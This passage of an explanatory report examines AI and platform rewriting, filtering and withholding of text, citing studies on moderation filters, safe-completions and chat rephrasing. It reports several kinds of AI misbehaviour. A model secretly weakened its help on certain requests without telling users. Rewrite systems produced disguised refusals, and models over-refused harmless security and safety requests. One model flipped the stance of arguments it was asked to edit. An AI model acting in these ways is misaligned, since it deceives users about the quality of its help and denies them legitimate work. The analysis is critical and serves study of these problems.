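x = 0.164 / 0.28 ≈ 0.586

So the group's opinion moves by about 0.086, almost three times as much as the first edit moved each post. It never reaches 0.8, because people's initial views keep pulling them back. Without the AI, everyone would have stayed at 0.5.

The size of the final shift depends heavily on how stubborn people are. If they gave half the weight to their initial view, the group would settle at about 0.527, slightly below the 0.53 in the first edited posts. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift is larger than the first only if m(1 − λ) > λ.

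Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with edits based on Gemma's actual behaviour and 60% of users relying on the AI. On abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single round of edits. The researchers drew the users' opinions and levels of stubbornness at random from a range they had chosen.

The worked example makes stronger assumptions. Everyone uses the same AI for every post, nobody rejects an edit, and the AI's pull never changes. Readers take edited posts at face value and always move towards the opinions they read. The model leaves out news, events, traditional media and changes in who sees whose posts. It also leaves out people who react against opinions they dislike and people who stop reading about bus lanes.

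The model is therefore a good explanation of how a small bias could grow, but a poor basis for predicting by how much. Nobody has yet measured the effect on a real platform, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study to do so.

### Which changes can software check?

A program can easily check some edits by comparing the original and the rewrite word by word. If a tool may only replace a name, a pronoun or a swear word from a list, the program can confirm that only that word changed and reject any rewrite that fails. This check would have caught the grammar correction that reversed the student's reason and the new hashtag on the climate post.

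Checking that a rewrite changed only the words its rule was allowed to change still wouldn't show that the change was right. The word swap that made a sentence deny that Andreja Pejić was a woman would pass this check.

Tone, anger and emphasis are much harder to check. Suppose a resident writes "This junction is fucking dangerous" and the software deletes the swear word. The edit passes the check and the claim is the same, but a councillor may now read an urgent warning as a routine remark. If the software rephrases the whole sentence, as Roblox's chat tool can do with a message, there is no short list of permitted changes to check the edit against.

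The only real test of how a sentence comes across is to ask people who read it. Röttger and colleagues needed about ten readers for each paragraph in their main study, which no site could arrange for every comment. Asking the author is more practical and would catch a reversed hashtag, but it is less reliable for tone. Writers in the study disliked the idea of AI changing how their emotions came across, but they edited its paragraphs no more often when warned that it might.

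## When may a platform rewrite what a person wrote?

A site can check a rewrite with the author, but in some conversations there isn't time. Since March 2026 the games platform Roblox has reworded swearing in players' chat without asking the sender, though it tells everyone in the chat when it does. Other platforms have changed users' work without telling anyone. Some tools only ask authors to reconsider or offer them a different wording.

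### How Roblox rephrases chat

Roblox used to replace text that broke its rules with hash marks. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* describes a hypothetical player who types "Watch out! There's a fkng monster on your ahhh!" to a friend, who sees only "###########". Under the new system, "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!" GamesBeat's *Roblox rolls out real-time rephrasing feature for profanity* reports that the software can delete the offensive word or swap it for a milder one.

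The software has to find the swearing before it can rephrase anything. Fixed rules catch some of it, and small, fast models trained for specific tasks catch more. If a small model's result is uncertain, the message goes to a much larger model that is better at judging context. Notebookcheck's *Roblox now rewrites profane chat in real time* reports that Roblox told developers a language model does the rephrasing, but that the company keeps it "highly prescriptive" and limited in scope.

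When Roblox rephrases a message, it tells everyone in the chat that it has done so. It also shows the sender which language isn't allowed. Roblox did not mention any way for the sender to refuse the new wording or for other players to see the original.

The feature works only in chat inside games, between age-checked players who are in similar age groups or are "Trusted Connections". It covers every language that Roblox's automatic translation supports. At launch it dealt only with profanity, and other parts of the safety system handle more serious behaviour.

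A rephrased message still counts as a violation, so a player who keeps trying to swear faces the same penalties as before. Without this rule, players could keep swearing without penalty and rely on the software to rephrase their messages. But the rule also makes false positives more harmful. In the monster message, "ahhh" is a way of getting "ass" past a filter, but in another message it could be a scream. If the software confused the two, it would change a harmless message and count it against the player who wrote it.

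### Does it work?

Two encouraging figures in Roblox's announcement come from tests of an earlier feature. In 2025 the company experimented with chat notifications, which tell players they have broken a rule, and with time-outs. Together these reduced filtered messages by 5% and consequences from abuse reports by 6%.

The figures predate rephrasing, so they don't measure its effect. They also don't separate the effect of the notifications from that of the time-outs. A fall in filtered messages could mean that players swore less, or that some found spellings the filter missed.

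Rephrasing might even encourage swearing. When the filter turned a player's warning about a monster into hash marks, the friend never got the warning, so the player had a practical reason not to swear next time. If the software delivers a clean version instead, only the notice and the threat of a penalty remain to discourage swearing.

Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports "a meaningful improvement in relevant safety metrics" since the launch, without naming the metrics or giving figures. The same update made the filter better at spotting personal information such as phone numbers, which could account for the improvement. Roblox had also begun requiring age checks for chat in January, which changed who was talking to whom. These results don't show how often players thought the new wording said what they meant, which is the main thing we would like to know about a rewriting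 tool.

The letter also says the software rewrites "certain messages" into "safer, more age-appropriate versions", which could cover a lot more than swearing. This may just be loose wording for investors. But the argument for rewriting people's messages without their consent is much stronger if the software only replaces a short list of swear words than if it replaces anything a company considers unsuitable.

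Critics have mostly worried about where the technique could lead. In Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*, Glyn Moody calls it a "dangerous proof of concept". He imagines a government using it to steer posts away from controversy and showing the new wording only to other people, so that authors never find out. Roblox avoids the most sinister part of this by notifying the sender, but it chose to do so, and the software would work just as well without the notice.

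Rephrasing also doesn't address the most serious complaints about Roblox. In August 2026, Australia's online safety regulator found that the platform still allowed adults to contact children (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes*). An adult can win a child's trust without swearing. In other places, the company can't moderate chat well enough to offer it. Al Shouk (2026) reports in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that Roblox has disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

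### What people objected to in silent edits

In November 2016 Reddit banned a forum devoted to Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about Hillary Clinton and a supposed paedophile ring at a Washington pizza restaurant. Users of a forum for Donald Trump's supporters responded with abuse aimed at Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman. Huffman used his administrator access to change some of their comments. According to The Next Web's *Reddit CEO secretly tampered with comments from Donald Trump supporters* (2016), he left the swearing in but replaced his username with those of the forum's moderators, so the users seemed to be insulting the people who ran their own forum.

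Huffman soon admitted it and said that Reddit's community team was "pretty pissed at me" (Fortune, 2016). A week later he apologised for "compromising the trust you all have in Reddit" (Engadget, *Reddit CEO apologizes for editing users' comments*, 2016). He also said the company was changing its internal controls to prevent a repeat (TechSpot).

Many of the comments Huffman edited were abusive, and some accused him of being a paedophile. Deleting them would presumably have brought only the usual complaints about censorship. By changing one word instead, he misquoted the people who wrote them and cast doubt on comments he never touched. Silicon Republic's *Reddit to take aggressive stance against ‘toxic’ users after Donald Trump win* (2016) notes that the episode showed that Reddit's engineers could alter practically any post. After that, anyone confronted with an embarrassing old comment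 could suggest that Reddit had written it.

Huffman made these edits by hand and out of irritation. YouTube's silent edits were automatic and had a more respectable purpose, but creators still complained for months before YouTube acknowledged on 20 August 2025 that it had been altering some Shorts, its short videos. Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, called it an experiment with "traditional machine learning technology" to reduce blur and noise, according to PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent*.

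The changes were small. *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users' Videos Without Their Consent* (PetaPixel, 2025) describes sharper wrinkles in clothes, smoother or more textured skin, and ears that sometimes warped. Some creators said the edits gave their work an artificial look they hadn't intended. The musician Rhett Shull posted a comparison of the same video on YouTube and Instagram, which more than 600,000 people watched. *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* (Koskie, 2025) points out that viewers hadn't known about the edits either.

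Requiring consent for every technical change would be unreasonable. Video sites compress uploads, for example, and few creators mind. A change becomes a problem when an audience would notice the result and attribute it to the creator. A viewer who thought Shull's face looked artificial would probably have blamed Shull, whether or not "AI" was the right word for the software.

Shull could at least prove his case, because Instagram had an unaltered copy. Someone who types a comment straight into a website usually has no other copy. If the site silently changed her words, she might not notice, and if she did, she would have only her memory as evidence against the site's records.

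### Asking authors to think again

Some platforms leave the text alone and warn the author instead. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) provides unusually good evidence of how authors respond, from a six-week randomised trial on Twitter in early 2021 with 219,052 users. All the users had tried to post a reply in English that a classifier scored as offensive. Half of them then saw a prompt, at most twice a day, that showed them their text and let them edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. The other half never saw the prompt.

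Before the trial, five raters judged each of 1,929 replies for which the classifier would have triggered the prompt, and at least three called the reply toxic in 95% of cases. A mistaken prompt did little harm, because the author could still press "Tweet" to post the reply.

Users who got the prompts sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.2 in the other group. They did not send significantly fewer replies overall, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven people out of conversations. Compared with the other group, 4.3% fewer users went on to write a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth.

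Authors sent 69% of the replies unchanged after seeing the prompt, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. But many of the revisions were hardly an improvement. Katsaros and colleagues examined 100 of them:

| What the author did | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| Removed a swear word or other attack | 37% |
| Made no real change | 23% |
| Disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks | 18% |
| Shortened a swear word | 9% |
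| Swapped one attack for another | 9% |
| Added an attack | 3% |

So people made only about 8% of the prompted replies milder (37% of 22%). Counting the cancelled replies as well, the prompt helped about 17% of the time.

The trial results are a useful correction to the figures Twitter had published earlier. *Twitter to ask users to rethink abusive messages* (Graff, 2021) reports the company's announcement that 34% of people who saw the prompt revised or deleted their reply. In the trial, 31% did, but nearly half of those people revised their reply without making it milder.

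The measured drop of 6.4% may also slightly overstate the effect. The researchers counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompts, so an insult disguised with enough asterisks to escape detection would have counted as an improvement. Twitter also funded the study and employed all three researchers at the time. On the other hand, the prompt applied to only some offensive replies. People in the comparison group sent about six offensive replies each but wrote only about two that met the conditions for a prompt.

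People were also most likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw the prompt, and increasingly likely to ignore it after that. A prompt like this suits people who have briefly lost their temper. It won't stop someone who means what they wrote, and its designers didn't intend it to.

### Offering authors better words

A tool can go further and suggest the new wording itself. In an October 2022 experiment with 1,574 people, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, one person got suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model.

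The software offered alternatives to that person's first message longer than four words, and then at every other turn, however polite the message already was. Each time, it showed three in random order. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right to hold it (for example, "I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one only made the message more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them, or send the original.

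The software made 2,742 suggestions, and people accepted about two thirds of them. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents and hear them out, and this increase reached about 6 points in conversations that ran to the full four rounds of suggestions. The people who received suggestions also became more respectful of opponents, but they did not enjoy the conversation more. Views on guns changed no more than in ordinary chats, and the benefits had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again nearly three months later.

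These gains are small but real, and the author approved every word. But the partner may have felt understood by someone who had only clicked on a sentence that expressed understanding. That is a mild form of the false sense of allyship, and it is hard to say how often it happened. Some people who clicked on "I can see you care a lot" presumably meant it and hadn't found the words.

The high acceptance rate should also be interpreted cautiously. Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewrites stayed on the same topics, but a rewritten message can still be about background checks and take the opposite side. Later experiments have shown that AI rewrites can shift opinions and that authors often accept the changes. An "accept" button works better as a safeguard if the author can see exactly what the software has changed.

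### Should the software rewrite, or block and ask?

The cases differ in who picked the final words and in who knew that anyone had changed them.

| Case | Who chose the final wording or look | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, 2016 | The chief executive | Neither authors nor readers |
| YouTube Shorts, 2025 | YouTube's software | Neither creators nor viewers |
| Roblox chat, 2026 | Roblox's software | Everyone in the chat |
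| Twitter prompt, 2021 | The author | The author |
| Gun policy chats, 2022 | The author | The author |

Platforms have very little reason to rewrite messages silently. A notice takes almost no effort to add, and if people would object to an edit once they knew about it, that is a reason not to make the edit. It is harder to choose between rewriting a message with a notice, as Roblox does, and blocking the message and asking the player to rephrase it.

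Roblox can fairly reply that its players were never free to swear. The alternative was "###########", so rephrasing gets more of their message through than before. Rephrasing is also faster than asking players to retype. Suppose 100 players type an urgent warning that contains a swear word. If the software rephrases them all and garbles three, 97 friends get the right warning in time. If it blocks them and asks for a new version, it garbles none, but perhaps 40 players give up or finish typing too late. These numbers are invented, but in a game like this, rephrasing would have to make a lot of mistakes to be worse than blocking.

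In a comment section, the same comparison favors leaving the rewriting to the author. Nobody needs to read an opinion about a bus lane within two seconds, so she can take a minute to rewrite it herself. If the platform did it for her, hardly any benefit would make up for the three garbled comments.

Blocking has a weakness too, because it can encourage players to disguise words the filter would catch. In the Twitter trial, more than a quarter of the revisions only disguised or shortened a swear word, even though users were free to post the original. A player who can't send a message until it passes the filter has a stronger reason to look for a spelling that gets through. Rephrasing removes some of that incentive because the message has already gone out.

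Protecting children is a weaker argument for rewriting than it seems, because hash marks hide a swear word from a child just as well as a milder phrase does. Rewriting makes the rest of the message readable, which helps adults too, but it doesn't make the child safer. The players also aren't all children. Roblox (2026) told shareholders that 27% of its age-checked users were adults at the end of June, and because the chat groups people by age, those adults will often be swearing at other adults.

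For urgent messages, a platform can also avoid rewriting by letting senders choose from ready-made phrases, which leave the software nothing to correct. In July Roblox introduced Quick Words, a set of such phrases for coordinating play, and players were soon sending more than five million of them a day. However, ready-made phrases let people say very little. Roblox's *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast-Follow Roadmap* (2026) told developers building their own sets that they could offer no more than 12 phrases, and could include "Enemy nearby" but not "Hello". Developers protested, and several asked what harm a greeting could do.

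Limiting rewrites to a short list of swear words makes them safer, but they can still change what a person meant. In "Hurry tf up!" the swearing only adds emphasis, so software can delete it without changing the request. But "Your castle is the shit" is a compliment and "Your castle is shit" is an insult, so replacing the swear word with "bad" in both would turn the compliment into an insult. "Fuck you" has no polite version that means the same thing, so any rewrite would hide the sender's hostility.

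It therefore seems best to let software rewrite a message only when the swearing is for emphasis and the message can't wait. If the swearing is part of an attack on someone, the software should block the message and ask the sender to rephrase it. It should never reword a threat or a request for a child's phone number, because a moderator needs to see the original.

Even when players swear for emphasis, Roblox could ask for their agreement and still get most of the benefit of rewriting. It could ask them once, in the settings, whether they want the software to clean up their swearing automatically. Players who agreed would lose no time in a game, and the rest would go back to hash marks. Roblox says it is working on more user controls, and this would be a good first one.

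## When should an AI model's own output be edited or withheld?

Correcting a model's own output does not need the special justification that Roblox needs for replacing words a player chose. If a chatbot writes a short biography of Sam, a trans man, and calls him "she", the developer can correct the pronoun without misquoting anyone or hiding anyone's hostility. The developer also built the model and is responsible for what it writes, as a publisher is responsible for mistakes in its own encyclopedia. Some people in the survey by Hossain and colleagues wanted developers to make such corrections, and wanted models to use a name or "they" where necessary.

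A user who asks a model a question has an interest in receiving its answer. Much of what a model writes is also the user's own expression, such as a letter they will sign or a scene in their novel. Changing that letter comes close to changing the user's words, whether or not courts treat AI output as protected speech.

### The same correction in a biography and a quotation

Suppose Sam's biography quotes what his old headteacher told a newspaper: "She will never make it as an engineer." Changing "she" to "he" corrects a mistake in the biography's own text, but in the quotation it would misreport what the headteacher said and make him look more respectful than he was. To avoid both misgendering Sam and misquoting the headteacher, the model could write that the headteacher had predicted Sam would fail as an engineer.

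Whether software should correct misgendering depends on the purpose of the text. A user who asks for a translation of the newspaper interview needs the "she" to stay, because the translation should show what the headteacher said. A novelist may want a villain to misgender Sam to show how cruel the villain is. Software that had fixed 97% of confirmed misgendering in a test could still ruin both texts by correcting them.

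In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says they should translate, summarise or fix the grammar of text the user supplies, even if they should not write such material themselves. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so working on it adds little risk. The model must not add harmful details or improve instructions for a crime, and the exception never covers sexual content involving minors.

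The Model Spec also covers a request for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites". OpenAI wants the model to quote a real slogan, identify it as extremist propaganda and explain why it is dehumanising. This seems right, since a student can't learn what was wrong with a slogan from a softened version of it.

The novelist's villain is a harder case because the user supplies the idea but the model writes the words, so an exception for the user's own text doesn't apply. A useful test is whether the scene needs the material. A villain has to sound hateful to be convincing, but a scene in which he builds a bomb doesn't need a usable parts list.

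### Where can a developer change an answer?

A developer can influence an answer before the model writes it, while the user is waiting, or after the user has begun to read.

| Where the change happens | What it does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes some answers more likely than others | An ordinary answer, a partial one or a refusal |
| Instructions | Adds the developer's rules to the user's request | The same, usually without the instructions |
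| Filter on the request | Stops the request or sends it to another model | A refusal message or the other model's answer |
| Filter on the answer | Checks what the model wrote before showing it | A short wait, then the answer or a refusal message |
| Rewrite and second check | Replaces a flagged answer and checks the replacement | A longer wait, then the new answer or a refusal message |
| Withdrawal | Takes back an answer that is already on the screen | Text that appears and then vanishes |

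Limits that a developer sets through training or instructions are the hardest for users to notice. If an answer leaves something out, the user can't tell whether the model lacked the information or the developer didn't want it mentioned.

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that checks the complete answer has to either delay the text or withdraw it later. Withdrawing it is a poor way to protect people from dangerous information, because the user may already have read it, but it at least shows that the company removed something. If the model can also take actions, such as sending an email, a check on its final answer may come too late to stop them.

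### Checking the request or the answer

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these filters on 1,250 requests that annotators wrote about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each request with no outside filter. People then rated how harmful each request and answer was, and how relevant the answer was. The researchers used these ratings to work out what users would have seen if Microsoft's commercial content filter had checked the requests, the answers or both. In another version, a small language model replaced each flagged answer, and the same filter checked the replacement once.

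| What the filter checks | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown | Requests that end in a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| The request | 47.8% | 1.3% | 49.8% |
| The answer | 85.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Both | 45.8% | 1.0% | 52.1% |
| The answer, with a rewrite | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Filtering requests blocked many conversations that would have ended safely, because a filter that checks only the request doesn't take the model's answer into account. The models gave harmful answers to only 37 of the 618 harmful requests.

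Checking answers isn't always better, though. If a company could accept harmful answers to at most 2% of these requests, it would have to choose a filter that checks requests from among the three that only block. Hu and colleagues recommend setting such a limit first, then choosing the most useful system that meets it.

The gap between these options is also much smaller in ordinary use than in the test, where almost half of the requests were harmful by design. In a replay of about 150,000 real requests, checking both the request and the answer blocked 0.149%, and checking only the answer blocked 0.114%. The options ranked in the same order in a second test, which used 5,654 public prompts, a different filter and AI graders, but there 84% of answers were useful with the request filter and 93% with the answer filter.

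The result for rewriting is less impressive than it looks. The filter flagged 120 answers, but the human ratings imply that only 16 of them were harmful, so rewriting mostly repaired damage done by the filter's false positives. A more precise filter would have left those answers alone. The filter also missed the other 30 harmful answers, which users would have seen with or without rewriting.

The "useful" answers also include refusals that engage with what the user asked. The system wrote refusals for 83 of the 120 flagged cases and attempted a real rewrite for the other 37. It showed 117 new texts after the second check, so at least 80 of them were refusals. A refusal with an explanation and an alternative is better than a stock message, but 95% useful doesn't mean that 95% of people got what they asked for.

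### What did the rewrites lose?

Hu and colleagues also read 109 of the new texts closely, 37 of them substantive rewrites and 72 refusals. The rewrites averaged 248 words, down from 382 in the original answers. The refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326. Many refusals used stock phrases such as "violates our policy" (39%) and "I can't assist" (38%).

One request was about fetish dating apps. The original answer named several and discussed their paid features. The rewrite recommended unnamed "community-driven platforms" for people interested in "alternative lifestyles" and "personal growth". It kept sensible advice about privacy and meeting strangers in public, and reviewers rated it safe and relevant, but it contained almost no information that would help someone choose an app.

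In another case, a user claimed that Hindus were less successful because they were not intelligent. The model's original answer explained that no credible science supports this and that education, opportunity and discrimination account for most differences between groups. Human raters found the answer harmless, but the filter flagged it, and the system replaced it with a short refusal that cited a policy against stereotypes and suggested looking at data. The refusal got the same top mark for relevance as the original answer, even though it would have left the user without a needed explanation.

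The most worrying losses were in answers about self-harm, where some rewrites dropped crisis line details. The audit can't show how often this happened because its records don't include the number of relevant cases. This loss is one of the easier ones to prevent, since a program could compare the helplines and phone numbers in the original and the rewrite and put back any that were missing.

In the public test, an AI judge classified 31 of the chosen system's 146 rewrites as disguised refusals. When the system had to rewrite every flagged answer and could not openly refuse, the count was 106 out of 230. No person checked these judgments, but it is plausible that a model forbidden to refuse would write something pleasant and general instead of answering. A user may take longer to notice this than an open refusal.

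### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

A developer can also train the model to leave dangerous details out of its answers, which may avoid the need for a rewrite. Earlier training often taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes why OpenAI moved away from this. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused another that asked for the same facts. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the risk came from the information in the answer.

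The new method teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and an alternative. During training, a program scores each response for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work, and the reward is the answer's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. To use invented scores, a refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. Precise instructions might be very helpful but get 0 for safety, so their reward would be 0. A general overview of well-known methods might get 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving it the highest reward, 0.7.

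Multiplying the scores can also favor a slightly too detailed answer over the safe overview. Such an answer, with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, would earn 0.72, a little more than the overview. How cautious the model becomes therefore depends on how much small violations lower the safety score.

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse and one trained to give partial answers. Human reviewers read their answers to 2,000 real requests related to illegal behaviour and rated 90% of the partial-answer model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the partial-answer model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. OpenAI tested its own models, and the biggest gain in helpfulness, as scored by its AI graders, was on malicious requests. The graders' scale gives a flat refusal the lowest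 mark, so part of that gain comes from politer and more informative refusals.

OpenAI's Model Spec applies the same idea to ordinary writing. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the forgery but offer to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision. In another, a user wants an advert for a roommate that includes the line "No white people". The model should write the advert without that line and tell the user that it left the line out. If the line were "No parents", the model should include it.

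If a user asks for an advert that includes a discriminatory line, leaving out the line and telling the user seems a good compromise. The user gets most of the advert, and can add the line by hand if they still want it. Leaving it out without telling them would be worse, since they might post the advert thinking it said what they had asked for.

Developers can improve refusals instead of replacing them all with partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests it refuses.

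### Should the user know that the model is holding back?

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Willison (2026) reports that the model's documentation included a policy of recognising requests about building the most advanced language models and limiting Fable's effectiveness without telling the user. A researcher could therefore have received deliberately weakened help that looked like the best Fable could produce.

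This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude may keep its reasons private, but should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". The blogger Zvi wrote in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that he thought this was a good rule for people too.

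After an outcry, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about a day. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", but warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. In a follow-up, Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and that developers using Fable through its programming interface would receive a reason. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic's promise that its own apps would show a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered.

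Honest users need to be told when a weaker model has answered them. The notice can be brief, though it also alerts malicious users that the system has reacted, which is an argument for secrecy. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a student who is debugging a program. Without a notice, she may spend a week on bad advice and conclude that her own idea was wrong, when she could have asked a colleague or used another tool.

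Secret limits also make people suspicious of answers that nobody tampered with, just as the silent edits at Reddit cast doubt on genuine comments. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* credits Anthropic with a quick change but says the change did not fully repair trust.

OpenAI has a similar rule for text its models omit because of local law. The response must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. This would be a sensible standard for other omissions too.

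### How often do models refuse needlessly?

A system that refuses everything would never show a harmful answer, but it would also be useless. Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe.

Of the 632 harmless requests in the study by Hu and colleagues, the filter on answers blocked 26, the filter on requests blocked 41, and the two together blocked 65, or about one in ten. With rewriting, none were blocked, although some users may still have received a refusal written for their request.

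Fable shows the same problem in a real product. When Fable launched, Anthropic said it had tuned the filters cautiously, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified interventions, so it isn't an error rate. It is also an average, and security researchers and biologists presumably triggered the filters far more often than most users.

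Security researchers complained about the limits on Anthropic's Fable model. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that Fable refused even to read a blog post that had some connection with cybersecurity. Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a switch to the older model, but he still thought it reasonable to start with strict limits and relax them over time.

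In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions in Fable 5.1. If so, Anthropic now thinks it can do without most of the earlier interventions. The figure doesn't measure how many of those were mistakes, because Anthropic could have reduced them by building a more accurate classifier or by accepting more risk.

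Unnecessary interventions are easier to defend in biology than in most subjects. Anthropic accepted them because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. A filter that prevents a catastrophe may be worthwhile even if most of its flags are wrong, but that does little to justify blocking a blog post. Anthropic's classifiers check requests and answers, and send flagged requests to Opus 5, a capable model that knows less about biology. A student with a harmless question still gets an answer, so a mistaken flag harms her less than a refusal would.

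### Are political requests treated evenly?

OpenAI applies the same rule on political persuasion to every cause. Its models may write a persuasive speech for any candidate if it addresses a general audience. They should not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use young Britons' money worries to stir them up against the government. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to use instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

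Neither commitment guarantees equal treatment. A model could follow the persuasion rule and still more readily detect manipulation in one party's speeches than in another's. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The promise about instructions covers only intentional bias, but a sentence like the one in X's instructions for Grok can unintentionally bias answers.

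The best evidence of uneven treatment so far concerns edits rather than refusals. In tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna turned some arguments against gun control into posts in favour of it. That would be worse than a refusal for someone who wanted help with such an argument, because a refusal leaves the argument intact.

A developer could test for uneven refusals by sending the model matched requests, such as 200 for speeches supporting gun control and 200 for speeches opposing it, with the same wording otherwise. If the model refused 4 of one set and 30 of the other, the difference would be hard to explain by chance. The developer should also have people from both sides read the speeches, because a model can accept every request and still write one side's speeches badly.

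## What does hiding or flagging a post change?

A platform usually hides or flags a post to change what people do, such as getting them to ignore a false rumour or stay civil in the replies. But the platform controls only what appears on the screen. Readers decide what to do next, and many of them don't trust the platform. We can use theory to work out which changes a platform could guarantee even if readers resisted, and experiments to learn what readers usually do, which is often quite different.

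### What can a moderator guarantee?

*Robust Content Moderation*, by the economists Kominers and Shapiro (2026), describes moderation as a game with three parties. A sender posts something about a fact that readers don't know, such as where Dana lives. A moderator sees the post and chooses what message to pass on. The moderator can leave the post alone, block it, flag it or secretly change it. A receiver sees only that message and then acts.

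Their main result is that a moderator can be sure of changing what readers do, whatever strategy the readers adopt, only by removing information. Moderation removes information when no rule would turn the moderated messages back into the ones readers would otherwise have seen. If such a rule exists, readers can apply it and act exactly as they would have without moderation. The mathematics goes back to David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s.

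Suppose someone angry about the bus lane posts Dana's house number. Readers already know that she lives at either 4 or 9 Mill Road, and think the two equally likely. One reader wants to turn up at her door and has time to try only one house.

| What the site does | What the reader sees | Reader's best chance of finding Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the post alone | The true number | 100% |
| Adds a warning about harassment | The true number and a warning | 100% |
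| Blocks the post | No number | 50% |
| Always swaps 4 and 9 | The wrong number | 100% for a reader who knows the rule |
| Swaps them if a coin lands heads | Either number, at random | 50% |
| Blocks the post only if it says 4 | "9" or a blank | 100% for a reader who knows the rule |

The warning might persuade a decent person to stay at home, but anyone can ignore it. A reader who knows about the fixed swap can still find Dana by going to the other house, although the swap looks much more drastic than a warning because the site is publishing a falsehood. A reader who doesn't know will bother Dana's neighbour. Swapping on a coin toss removes the information, because the number on the screen no longer depends on where she lives. If the software swaps the numbers with probability q, the reader's best chance of picking the right house is the larger of q and 1 − q, so swapping 30% of the time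 would leave the reader with a 70% chance.

In the last row, hiding the number reveals it if readers know that the software blocks only one of the two numbers. They can then work out the address from the blank.

A sender can also adapt. If the site blocks "4 Mill Road", the sender can write that Dana's house number is two squared, or post the address on another site. Kominers and Shapiro show that a moderator then has to block every form in which a sender could convey the information. That may also prevent good uses of it. In one of their examples, bomb-making instructions would also help someone make fertiliser. Blocking Dana's address will likewise stop a friend from sending her flowers, but that seems a minor loss.

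Blocking a post doesn't always remove information about its subject. If a man would call a vaccine dangerous whatever the evidence showed, readers learn nothing about the vaccine from his post. Deleting it therefore can't guarantee that anyone will get vaccinated, since a reader who would have believed him can still refuse the vaccine without reading the post.

### Changing the words is easier than changing the reader

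The result is about what people do. A site that only wants the word "moron" off the page can delete it, and this works whatever readers do. Kominers and Shapiro call this moderating the mode of expression, and it doesn't require removing any information about the world.

However, deleting the insult may not change how people respond to it. Dana can still see from "Dana, you are a [removed]" that someone insulted her. Kominers and Shapiro give a more serious example. An extremist posts bomb-making instructions along with abuse of some group, and a follower will build the bomb only if the abuse is there. If the site redacts the abuse, the follower can infer from the redaction that it was there, and build the bomb anyway.

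Readers may also want to know the author's attitude, and the same test applies. Silently correcting pronouns removes that information, because no rule would let Sam work out which messages the software had changed. A notice leaves most of it in place.

### Do people ignore warning labels?

A fact-check label leaves the post readable, so the theory implies that it can't guarantee any change in how readers act. A reader who thinks the fact-checker's verdicts are unrelated to the truth will act as if the label weren't there. Kominers and Shapiro prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a reader can always hold a consistent set of beliefs that justifies ignoring this kind of policy. Explaining how the fact-checkers work would not necessarily help, because the reader doubts whether they tell the truth.

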